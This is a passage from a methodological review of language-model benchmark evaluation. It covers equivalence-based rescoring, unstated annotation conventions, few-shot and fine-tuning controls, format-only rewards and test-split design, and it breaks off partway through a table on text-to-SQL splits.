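Pei and colleagues also built a scorer from OpenAI's o3, a language model, which agreed with their experts on 91.8% of the 585 queries. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 88.9% with the o3 scorer and 55.7% under execution match. CSC-SQL, a system fine-tuned for the task, scored 78.3% and 71.5% respectively. It therefore led GPT-5 by 16 points under execution match but trailed it by 11 with the o3 scorer. Pei and colleagues attribute the small gap between the two scores for fine-tuned systems to training, which taught these systems the style of BIRD's training set. That fits the pattern in the Wikidata experiment. However, o3 and GPT-5 come from the same company, and o3 may favour queries written as it would write them.

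### Test equivalence before re-scoring

A reviewer of *ReCOGS* worried that researchers might keep reformatting the formulas until the scores rose. Wu and colleagues reply that this does little harm if the new formulas are true in exactly the same situations as the old ones. An evaluator should therefore prove or test equivalence before re-scoring, because a looser comparison will usually raise the score whether or not the extra answers it accepts are correct.

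An automated theorem prover can often check whether two logical formulas are equivalent. In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) trained a small model to translate English sentences into formulas, then used a prover to check whether the output and the reference each follow from the other. Exact match accepted 67.4% of the outputs and the prover 68.9%, so requiring the exact written form lowered the score by only 1.5 points. A popular measure of overlap between the parts of two formulas gave 0.88, and anyone relying on it could have missed that nearly a third of the formulas were wrong. For example, it gives half marks to a formula that makes the eater into the thing eaten.

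This model had learned from formulas in a standard layout, with the variables renumbered in order. When Funakura and colleagues trained it on the same formulas in the original, less regular layout, exact match was 32.2%, while the overlap score was almost unchanged at 0.87. As with COGS, the choice of notation mattered more in training than in scoring.

For database queries, the evaluator can search for a database on which the predicted and reference queries return different results, and if one is found, read the question to see which query is right. Where this is impractical, it helps to loosen the comparison in steps and report every score. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) does this with three versions of execution match: a strict one, one that ignores column order, and one that also allows extra columns. The differences between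 the scores show how much each rule lowers the score, and a reader can inspect the queries that only the loosest version accepts.

In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), 73.5% of 3,840 responses to questions about a crime database matched the reference. A language model then accepted another 459 as equivalent, which raised the score to 85.5%. Nobody audited its decisions, although many of the responses were duplicates and one person could have read the 106 distinct pairs of query and reference behind the 459 in a day or two.

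Any equivalence test will reject a query for the ten largest lakes if the reference query is for the four largest, because the two return different rows on any database with more than four lakes. A prover or a separating database would only confirm the rejection.

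## Stating the convention or showing examples of it

An evaluator can test whether the four-row convention in the lake benchmark lowered a model's score by adding the convention to the prompt and running the same questions again. The new prompt might include the instruction "If a question asks for the largest of something, return four rows", or a few solved questions that follow the convention. The model gets no further training. If the unstated convention was the problem, the score should go up.

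The added text may also help with the task itself. Suppose the model answers a share c₀ of the questions correctly before the change and c₁ after it. The false-rejection rate falls from r₀ to r₁, and the false-acceptance rate a stays the same. Then

gain = c₀(r₀ − r₁) + (c₁ − c₀)(1 − r₁ − a).

The first term is the marks previously lost to the convention, and the second is real improvement at the task. The model from the lake example, with c₀ = 0.80, r₀ = 0.40 and a = 0.05, scored 0.49. If a few solved examples lower r to 0.10 and raise c to 0.84, the new score is 0.76. About 24 points of the gain come from the convention and about 3 from better answers. A single rerun gives only the total, so the evaluator needs control runs to estimate the two parts.

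The wording of the convention should come from the annotators' guidelines or from training items. An evaluator who writes it after reading failed test questions has fitted the prompt to the test set.

### An untrained model in 24 papers' evaluations

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the model in each of 24 papers from language-processing conferences with Jev, a commercial model. Jev takes a question and a list of options, each with a name and a definition, and returns a probability for every option without generating text. Šuppa and Kopčan kept each paper's metric and, as far as they could, its test items. They took the wording of the questions from the paper's own prompts, guidelines and label definitions, and gave Jev no solved examples.

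Jev beat the paper's method or came within half a point of it on 12 of the 46 test sets. These were all 8 of the test sets where the method had not learned from the paper's labelled data, and 4 of the 38 where it had. Unstated conventions would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary learning. Researchers may also be more likely to train a model when prompting doesn't work well.

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the other 34 test sets. The most common, on 18 of them, was an annotation convention not stated in the label's name. Very large sets of labels accounted for 4, coarse probabilities for 1, and other or unclear causes for 11. One of the 18 contains 900 social media posts with six types of implicit hate speech. Its annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even if the posts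 don't call for violence. The annotators gave this label to 150 posts, but Jev gave it to only 85.

The figure of 18 is a fairly uncertain judgment. A language model drafted the causes and an author checked them, keeping the draft's choice on 27 of the 34 sets (kappa 0.67, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.86). Because this kappa measures how often the author changed the draft, it is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people working separately would be. Only five of the 18 are rated high confidence. One rule for assigning causes was also partly circular, because it counted a shortfall as a convention if a rewritten question that stated a convention scored better, though the improvement may have had another cause.

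Three decision models from other companies attempted 17 of these 18 test sets and also fell short on all 17. The shortfall is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Jev, but the models could still share a real weakness.

### Adding the missing sentences

Šuppa and Kopčan also ran a direct test by adding 65 sentences that state a convention to the original questions. They took these sentences from 20 of the question sets produced in a separate experiment, which used 500 labelled training examples per task to search for better questions. In that experiment, a language model proposed new wordings, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learned to turn Jev's answers into the dataset's labels.

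Scores rose by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Both versions had the same adjustment for how often each label occurs, so the gain came from the sentences. The full optimised questions had added 14.4 points. Deleting the sentences from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and deleting the same amount of other text had a similar effect.

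The gain was positive on average for all 11 tasks tested, but uneven. On EZ-STANCE, where the model decides whether a tweet is for or against something, sentences from three question sets added 9.6, 9.2 and 1.6 points. Without EZ-STANCE, the average gain over the other question sets was only about 1.7 points. On the hate speech posts, sentences from two question sets changed the score by −0.8 and +2.5 points, and neither change was significant. Yet the full optimised questions raised Jev's score on those posts from 42 to 61, close to the trained method's 60.

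The direct test showed that some conventions lowered Jev's scores, but stating them in a sentence recovered only a small part of the shortfall. The test may underestimate the importance of conventions, because the original questions already included the papers' own definitions, and the language model had to guess the remaining conventions from Jev's mistakes. A model can also learn a convention without being told it. In TB-Dense, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, annotators chose the label "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a specific order. Jev scored 54 with the original question, which included this rule. Adjusting its answers for the frequency of each label, without changing the question, raised the score to 60. With the optimised question from the first run, which left out the 80% rule, Jev scored 62. Most of the gain probably came from learning how often the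 annotators had used each label.

### Written guidelines and models that ignore them

Guidelines written for human annotators can have a much larger effect. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, asked models to mark the names of diseases and other entities in medical abstracts. An answer counted only if its type and its exact start and end matched the reference. Adding the guidelines to a short prompt raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73 on the NCBI Disease dataset. The increase was smaller on the BC5CDR dataset, from 0.80 to 0.85, and only 0.02 on BioRED.

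The difference between the datasets fits the convention account. NCBI Disease divides disease names into four types, including "modifier" and "composite mention", and nobody could guess from those names exactly how the annotators separated the types. BC5CDR has only two types, chemicals and diseases. The annotators also had the guidelines, so a model tested without them has to guess conventions that the annotators were given. Trained models have scored about 0.92 on NCBI Disease, though on different test items, so a gap probably remained even with the guidelines.

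If the score doesn't rise, the convention may still be the cause, because some models can't apply the guidelines. Given the same guidelines on NCBI Disease, one version of DeepSeek scored 0.29, while the version that reasons before answering scored 0.55.

Models may also choose an option by its name and ignore its definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 1,200 yes/no questions in which each option had a written definition, then swapped the two definitions. A model that follows definitions would switch its answer and so choose the same definition as before. Jev chose a different definition on 32.5% of the questions, but on only 2.1% when the options were called 0 and 1. Swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" creates an extreme conflict between name and definition. A dataset that uses "Incitement to Violence" for posts without any incitement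 creates a milder one.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports the same tendency in open models with a similar design. For one of them, accuracy on ordinary classification tasks was about 85% with or without the definitions. When the rule appeared only in the definitions, renaming the options to A and B raised accuracy by 15 points.

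An evaluator who states a convention and sees no gain should therefore try neutral option names before ruling out the convention as the cause of the low score. Neutral names can themselves lower accuracy, so the evaluator should report scores with both the original and the neutral names. On questions with three to sixteen options, Sun and colleagues found that replacing the names with letters cut one open model's accuracy from 56% to 28%.

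### Three solved examples

Examples are useful when nobody has written the convention down. In the GRASP study, Walter and Bast compared prompts with no examples, three random examples and three examples similar to the question. The examples came from each benchmark's own training set. These are the F1 scores on samples of up to 200 questions per benchmark:

| Model | Examples | WebQuestionsSP | WikiWebQuestions | QALD-10 |
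|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 46.1 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Random | 57.4 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Similar | 71.0 | 79.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 40.8 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Random | 45.0 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Similar | 65.9 | 76.2 | 65.0 |

With samples this small, differences of three or four points may be noise.

Random examples show how the benchmark's makers generally write queries, including any conventions about limits or columns. Similar examples also show this, but are more likely to contain the property or query pattern that the question needs. On WebQuestionsSP, GPT-4.1 mini gained 11.3 points from random examples and another 13.6 from similar ones. The 11.3-point gain is the better estimate of how much general conventions and basic knowledge of the database help. The additional gain from similar examples depends on the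 training set containing near-copies of the test questions.

Random examples did not help either model on WikiWebQuestions, the Wikidata version of the same questions. So the first gain, of 11.3 points, must have come from something specific to the Freebase version, either the way Freebase stores facts or the habits of the people who wrote those queries. Knowledge of Freebase is likely a large part of it, since the larger GPT-4.1, given no examples but allowed to review its own queries, scored 62.2 on WebQuestionsSP, more than GPT-4.1 mini scored with random examples.

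On QALD-10, similar examples did no better than random ones, and neither kind clearly helped. Each query pattern occurs only about twice on average in the whole dataset, so a similar-looking question often needs a different query. Walter and Bast also observe that similar examples help most where the training and test sets are alike. The conventions that three examples can convey probably lower the models' scores on QALD-10 only slightly, provided the training examples follow the same conventions as the test set.

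### When the examples contain the answer

The main objection to this check is that a model may learn the task from the examples, or copy part of the answer from them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the copying directly. They had models classify political texts from three datasets: reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. For each text, they retrieved the most similar training texts and put them in the prompt with their labels.

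On the political violence reports, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored an F1 of 0.45 with only the label names, 0.55 with the written definitions and 0.78 with the retrieved examples. Mishra and colleagues then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours. On the two tasks where examples had helped substantially, this vote recovered 74% to 93% of the gain. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons they ran.

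The vote shows that a system with no understanding of the categories could have made most of the gain, so the gain is poor evidence that the model could already do the task. Conventions may still have mattered, because the neighbours' labels follow the annotators' conventions too. For database queries, an evaluator could take the query from the most similar training question, replace the entity with the one in the new question, and score the result. If this method scores nearly as well as the model does with similar examples, the examples have mostly supplied the answers.

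### Examples without useful content

An evaluator can measure the effect of format alone by using examples that show the required form but are unrelated to the question. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Widely used scoring programs took the last number in a response as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a box earlier in the text. Eight solved examples raised the scores. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx" and kept only the phrase "So the answer is ...", part of the gain remained. When they masked that phrase too, the scores fell back to about the level without examples.

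Once the extractor was corrected to read the box, recent models generally did as well or better without examples, so the original gain came mostly from a format mismatch. The examples still helped some weaker or older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, presumably because those models learned something from the worked solutions. That learning is the second term in the equation above.

### Examples with wrong labels

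A model can't learn a labelling convention from examples whose labels are random. If examples still raise the score after the evaluator shuffles their labels, the gain came from something else, such as the list of possible labels or the layout of the answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that random labels barely reduced performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and that the set of labels, the kind of text and the overall format mattered more.

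It is hard to predict whether newer models would give the same result. When Mishra and colleagues exchanged two labels in otherwise identical examples, the models' predictions moved towards the exchanged labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful text. But according to Sun and colleagues, when an experiment inverted the labels for eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, none ever adopted the new meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same design, comparing correct and inverted labels in small models. A model that ignores the labels in its examples can't learn a convention from them either, so if its score stays flat when examples are added, that doesn't show whether the convention matters.

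The evaluator should shuffle the labels among the examples and make sure they stay mixed. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that when all eight examples carried the same label, accuracy dropped to 12% or less on a task where the models scored 51% to 86% with mixed labels. An evaluator could mistake a drop caused by identical labels for evidence that the model had been learning from the correct ones.

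Even a properly mixed control can't show whether the model learned a convention or a real skill from the examples. If wrong labels remove the gain, the model needed the correct labels, but it could have used them to learn either. Written guidelines help because an evaluator can read each rule and decide whether a competent user would have expected it.

### How the gain grows with the number of examples

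A model should need only one or two examples to learn a simple convention, such as a limit of four rows, so its score should jump and then level off. The score should rise more slowly if the model is learning a subtle boundary between labels, or a skill. It's worth running the test with one, two, four, eight and more examples to distinguish these cases. With the corrected extractor, Cheng and colleagues found almost no improvement at any number of examples for two Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that neither format nor method was limiting their scores.

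Šuppa and Kopčan test a much larger range of label counts. They report the share of the gap between Jev's untrained score and the score of the paper's method that a change closes. For the seven tasks whose optimised questions contained no solved examples, they kept the questions fixed and refitted the logistic regression on fewer labels. The median share was −2% with 50 labels, 10% with 100, 42% with 250 and 57% with 400. If the gap came from a single missing sentence stating the convention, it would not close so slowly. However, logistic regression is unreliable with few labels, which explains some of the slope.

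The complete results cover 13 tasks, each with 500 labels for training and another 376 to 1,000 for choosing between versions. Adjusting for label frequencies closed a median 23% of the gap. The optimised questions closed a median 72% (95% interval for the median, 41% to 97%), and fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same labels closed a median 97%. Eight of the tasks were chosen because conventions seemed to cause large gaps. The other five were chosen by a fixed rule, and their medians were almost the same, at 72% for the optimised questions and 100% for fine-tuning.

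These results suggest that the untrained model was usually missing something that a capable model can learn from roughly a thousand labelled items. A model would probably not acquire an entirely new ability from so few, but it could easily learn which features of a text decide its label. Because a competent user would care about some of those features, the 97% is an upper estimate of how much of the gap conventions could explain on these tasks. The 2.5 points from stated conventions are closer to a lower estimate.

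## Giving every model the same training before comparing

A model may not apply a convention stated in its prompt, and three solved examples cannot convey everything that a fine-tuned model learned from thousands. An evaluator can instead train every model on the same data before comparing them. In the lake benchmark, the untrained model (c = 0.80, r = 0.40) scored 0.49 and the weaker fine-tuned model scored 0.59. If both were trained on the 800 training pairs, r would be about 0.05 for both, and the stronger model would score 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the weaker one. This calculation assumes that training changes only r, but training usually raises c too, and it is hard to tell by how much.

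### Practice on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe how one model may beat another only because it was trained more on the kind of question a benchmark uses, even if neither model has seen the benchmark's own questions. Developers may mix question-and-answer exercises into a model's early training, or choose web text because it raises benchmark scores. Neither practice is cheating, but some developers do much more of it than others, and few publish their data.

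The study covered 56 base models (models without further training to follow instructions), the newest from mid-2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − e) + θN + g.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, e is the point on the log scale where scores begin to rise above guessing, g is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

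They then adjusted for practice in three steps:

1. They collected training data for each kind of question. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections.
2. They fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, with three passes through it.
3. They tested every model again and refitted the equation.

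The newer models' lead fell to nearly zero on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training, and some that had scored at chance level rose by more than ten points. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21 places.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the older models one pass of the same training. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups received the full training, this lead disappeared too. The method can therefore remove an advantage that comes from practice, but it might also remove other advantages. If the newer models had learned more mathematics from better data, training on 600,000 problems could have let the older ones catch up.

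### The same questions without letters

The MMLU result has better support, because it also appears without any extra training. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model outputs a letter. In the *cloze* format, the prompt contains only the question, and the scorer takes the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put MMLU in cloze format, the newer models had no significant lead.

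They also did the reverse with ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense test of picking the sensible ending to a passage. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in the usual cloze format, but they had a large lead when the questions had lettered options. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice data removed that lead. The newer models were evidently better at answering with letters, and probably knew little more than the older ones.

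The practice data supports this reading. Wang and Heckel, whose own method is described below, object that it is mostly reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests knowledge. It is therefore poor preparation for MMLU's content, so the gains more likely come from learning the format.

A chance-level score in this format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which is 17 times smaller.

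The adjustment was less effective on some newer benchmarks. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems from MATH. Most of the practice questions had only four options, and cutting MMLU-Pro's questions to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. Better-matched practice might remove the rest of the lead, or the newer models might really be slightly better.

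### Training on each benchmark's own examples

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's own training set, a method they call *train-before-test*. Practice questions from elsewhere teach a model to answer with a letter, but a benchmark's own training set also teaches its conventions, such as how its annotators chose between two labels. The combined model in the Wikidata experiment almost caught up on SimpleQuestions through this kind of training.

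Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning raised τ only to 0.61.

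Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones. τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28 among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and from 0.15 to 0.43 among those with 9 to 10 billion. Someone choosing between two models of similar size would still find that their ranking depends on the benchmark.

Better agreement also doesn't prove the new rankings are right, since the training could have imposed its own order. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. They measured it before any fine-tuning, on texts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, the perplexity ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). This suggests that the training mostly revealed an existing order, though much of that order is probably due to model size. For instruction-tuned models,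 the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51).

Giving every model the same training may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one of them could gain by changing only its own. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

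### Adapting models without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect the results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

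Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model trains on a single example with a known answer, mainly to learn the required format. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and the training provisionally treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that match it. Apart from the one example, the method uses the test questions without their answers.

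Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training before comparing them on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K, which asks for a number, and MathQA, which asks for a letter. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On MATH-500, the choice of the single example changed the score by less than a point. When they trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves, the scores were nearly equal, so the models had not simply memorised answers to particular questions.

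They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model received the same two-stage training, this lead almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept a consistent lead.

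However, the 27-point lead comes from scores in the original papers, while Wang and Heckel scored the adapted models themselves, so part of the lead may have disappeared because the prompt or the answer extractor changed. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the base version's MATH-500 score rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5%, while the fine-tuned version's fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The extra training could have made the fine-tuned version worse, but differences between the evaluations seem at least as likely an explanation. Scoring every model in Wang and Heckel's own set-up before the extra training would have separated the two effects.

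They also tried the method on a set of clinical cases in which the model has to name the diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, which is below chance, to 42.3%. The first stage was essential for another small model. Without it, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a majority vote rewards any answer that the model gives often enough.

### Rewards for format alone

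To find out how much of a gain comes from format, an evaluator can train a copy of the model with a reward for the required format, whether or not the answer is right. In a study of spurious rewards, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing a boxed expression. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards added even more than the format reward, so training can raise this model's score without rewarding either format or correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show that half of the normal gain comes from format. The doubts about the study's low baseline apply here too.

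Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the same kind of control for a method that rewards a model for being confident in its own output. They trained six instruction-tuned models separately on each of five benchmarks. Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. These are the average scores over the six models:

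| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH-500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The format reward added 2.8 points on average, and the confidence reward added 5.7. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their method improves reasoning and not just format. This is plausible, since the confidence reward did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. Format seems to matter most on GPQA, where the average score before training was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give a readable answer to some questions.

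The format-only control has a weakness. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward raised the average over the five benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.8, but so did a random reward. The format reward's gain on this model may therefore have had nothing to do with format. A format-only control should come with a random-reward control.

### Strict and lenient accuracy during training

Scoring every response in two ways gives a more direct measure. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers given inside a box or answer tags. *Strict* accuracy counts only correct answers in that form. *Lenient* accuracy also counts a correct final number elsewhere in the text. The *tag rate* is the share of responses that use the required form, whether or not the answer is correct.

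| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before short training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before long training | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After long training | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Short training more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only about 3 points, so most of the apparent progress came from writing answers in the place the scorer checked. The long run continued for another 2,000 steps and raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. About 11 of the 36 points gained under strict scoring therefore remained under lenient scoring, which ignores format.

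Du and colleagues call the 11-point improvement a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, which is the most likely explanation. The evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals for the short run imply a test of only 120 problems. If the long run used the same number, the gain is 13 problems, and treating the two results as independent samples gives a range from about −1 to +23 points. The lenient scorer may also read a boxed answer more reliably than a number in running text, in which case some of the gain would still come from formatting.

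They also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that breaks it into parts that people can often interpret. The parts that training strengthened most respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Artificially strengthening these parts in the untrained model raised its strict accuracy to 19.2% and its tag rate to 60.0%, slightly above the levels after short training. Because this worked without any training, short training probably taught the model very little mathematics.

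### Whether the training creates the ability

The main objection to all these methods is that the extra training may create the capability it is supposed to reveal. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their adjustment to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. But athletes came to value altitude training because it makes them better runners, and the objection is that extra training may likewise make models more capable.

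Training the models before comparing them may teach them something new, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to choose a model to fine-tune, the ranking after fine-tuning is the right one, even if every model learned something new. It is a serious problem when the aim is to explain a low score, because a model that scores 20% before training and 70% after may have known the material all along or may have learned it from the training set.

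The adjusted MMLU scores are much better evidence of existing ability than the adjusted GSM8K scores. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can certainly teach a model some mathematics, while reading comprehension exercises can't teach it much of the law or medicine in MMLU.

Wang and Heckel's method may not avoid the problem, even though one labelled example adds almost no outside knowledge, because a majority vote can make a model more accurate without any change of format. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of its attempts and spreads its errors over many different answers. The correct answer wins the vote and the training rewards it. The model may then give that answer nearly every time, which is a real improvement for someone who asks the question only once.

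Prabhudesai and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is considerable. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with majority voting alone, its average over the five benchmarks rose by 5.6 points, about twice as much as with the format reward. That model already follows instructions, so format probably accounts for a larger share of the gain in base models. Still, Wang and Heckel go too far in suggesting that many reported gains are artefacts of familiarity with the task. Their results fit equally well if earlier fine-tuning had made the models more reliable and the base model then became more reliable in the same way.

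Du and colleagues provide a test of this view with 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before this training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, but only 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. It could already find the solutions, and training made it find them more often. Whether this counts as a new capability is partly a matter of definition, but the model clearly improved at a task where the user wants one correct answer.

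### Signs of format and signs of learning

Gains from learning the format should appear early in training. In Du and colleagues' experiment, about 86% of the strengthening inside the model happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in the parts related to format, while reasoning improved more slowly.

A second sign, as in the tests with prompts, is that a few examples are enough. Du and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with solved examples in the prompt:

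| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with solved examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, the examples produced nearly the whole gain, so the base model probably lacked little more than the right way to answer. On the harder MATH-500, the examples produced about a third of the gain, and the remaining 16 points are more likely to reflect learning.

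A third sign is that the gain transfers to other content, since a habit such as boxing the answer works for any subject. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3. Similarly, training on the MMLU practice data removed the newer models' lead on HellaSwag, which tests something quite different. Gains that build up slowly, need many examples and remain under lenient scoring are better evidence of learning.

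These signs miss some conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan's results suggest that a boundary between two labels can be as slow to learn as a skill. Such a boundary won't transfer to a dataset whose annotators drew it differently, so an evaluator can distinguish a convention from a skill only by testing the trained model on data from another source.

### What the method cannot say about a released model

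Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, which train-before-test measures, from its performance as released. Most people use a model without fine-tuning it, so a high score after training does not guarantee that the model will perform as well for them. If a model ignores a format that the prompt clearly requests, its low score before training reflects a real fault, even if an hour of training would correct it.

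The method also can't be used on many of the models that people most want to compare, because some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. Even for open models, it takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 hours of processor time on fine-tuning and 400 on testing. In a small trial on GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long as a direct test, while Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long. Their method does not suit code, because two correct programs can differ in almost every line and a majority vote would treat them as different answers.

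If a model can be fine-tuned, the evaluator should publish its scores before and after fine-tuning, along with the training data. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is to put the same solved examples in every model's prompt, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this removes only part of the difference in training.

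## Choosing test splits that support a claim of generalisation

A model that has learned a dataset's conventions, such as keeping four rows, will go on scoring well as long as the test questions come from the same makers. To test whether it generalises further, an evaluator needs questions that differ from the training data in known ways. Splitting one dataset by query or by topic changes the content but keeps the conventions. Using somebody else's dataset changes both, so a low score there can come from the new content or the new conventions.

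### What a random split shares

The test set of the lake benchmark is a random fifth of its 1,000 questions. Suppose that n of the 1,000 use the same query template, such as "sort the lakes by some column and keep the first four". If one of these lands in the test set, the chance that at least one other lands in the training set is about

1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 80% for n = 2, 96% for n = 3 and 99.8% for n = 5. The same formula applies to the name of a particular lake, and to a convention, which will usually affect far more than five questions. A random split therefore puts nearly every convention on both sides, even if the makers have removed all exact duplicates.

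### Splitting by question or by query

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the choice of split can matter. The usual text-to-SQL split put each question in either training or test, but the same SQL query could appear in both, with the question worded differently or a different name in the query. The paper called this a *question split* and proposed a *query split* to complement it. The query split replaces the names and numbers in every query with variables, treats queries that are then identical as one, and puts all the questions for that query on the same side. If some training questions ask which courses a certain professor teaches and others ask which courses take place on a Friday, a good system should be able to answer a question that combines the two conditions, but only the query split tests this properly.

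They also built a deliberately limited system. It collects templates from the training queries, picks one for each new question and fills the gaps with words from the question. Since it can't write a query whose template it hasn't seen, it has to score zero on a query split. The table gives its accuracy beside the best score that any of five other systems reached on each split:

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template filler, question split | Template filler, query split | Best other, question split | Best other, query split |
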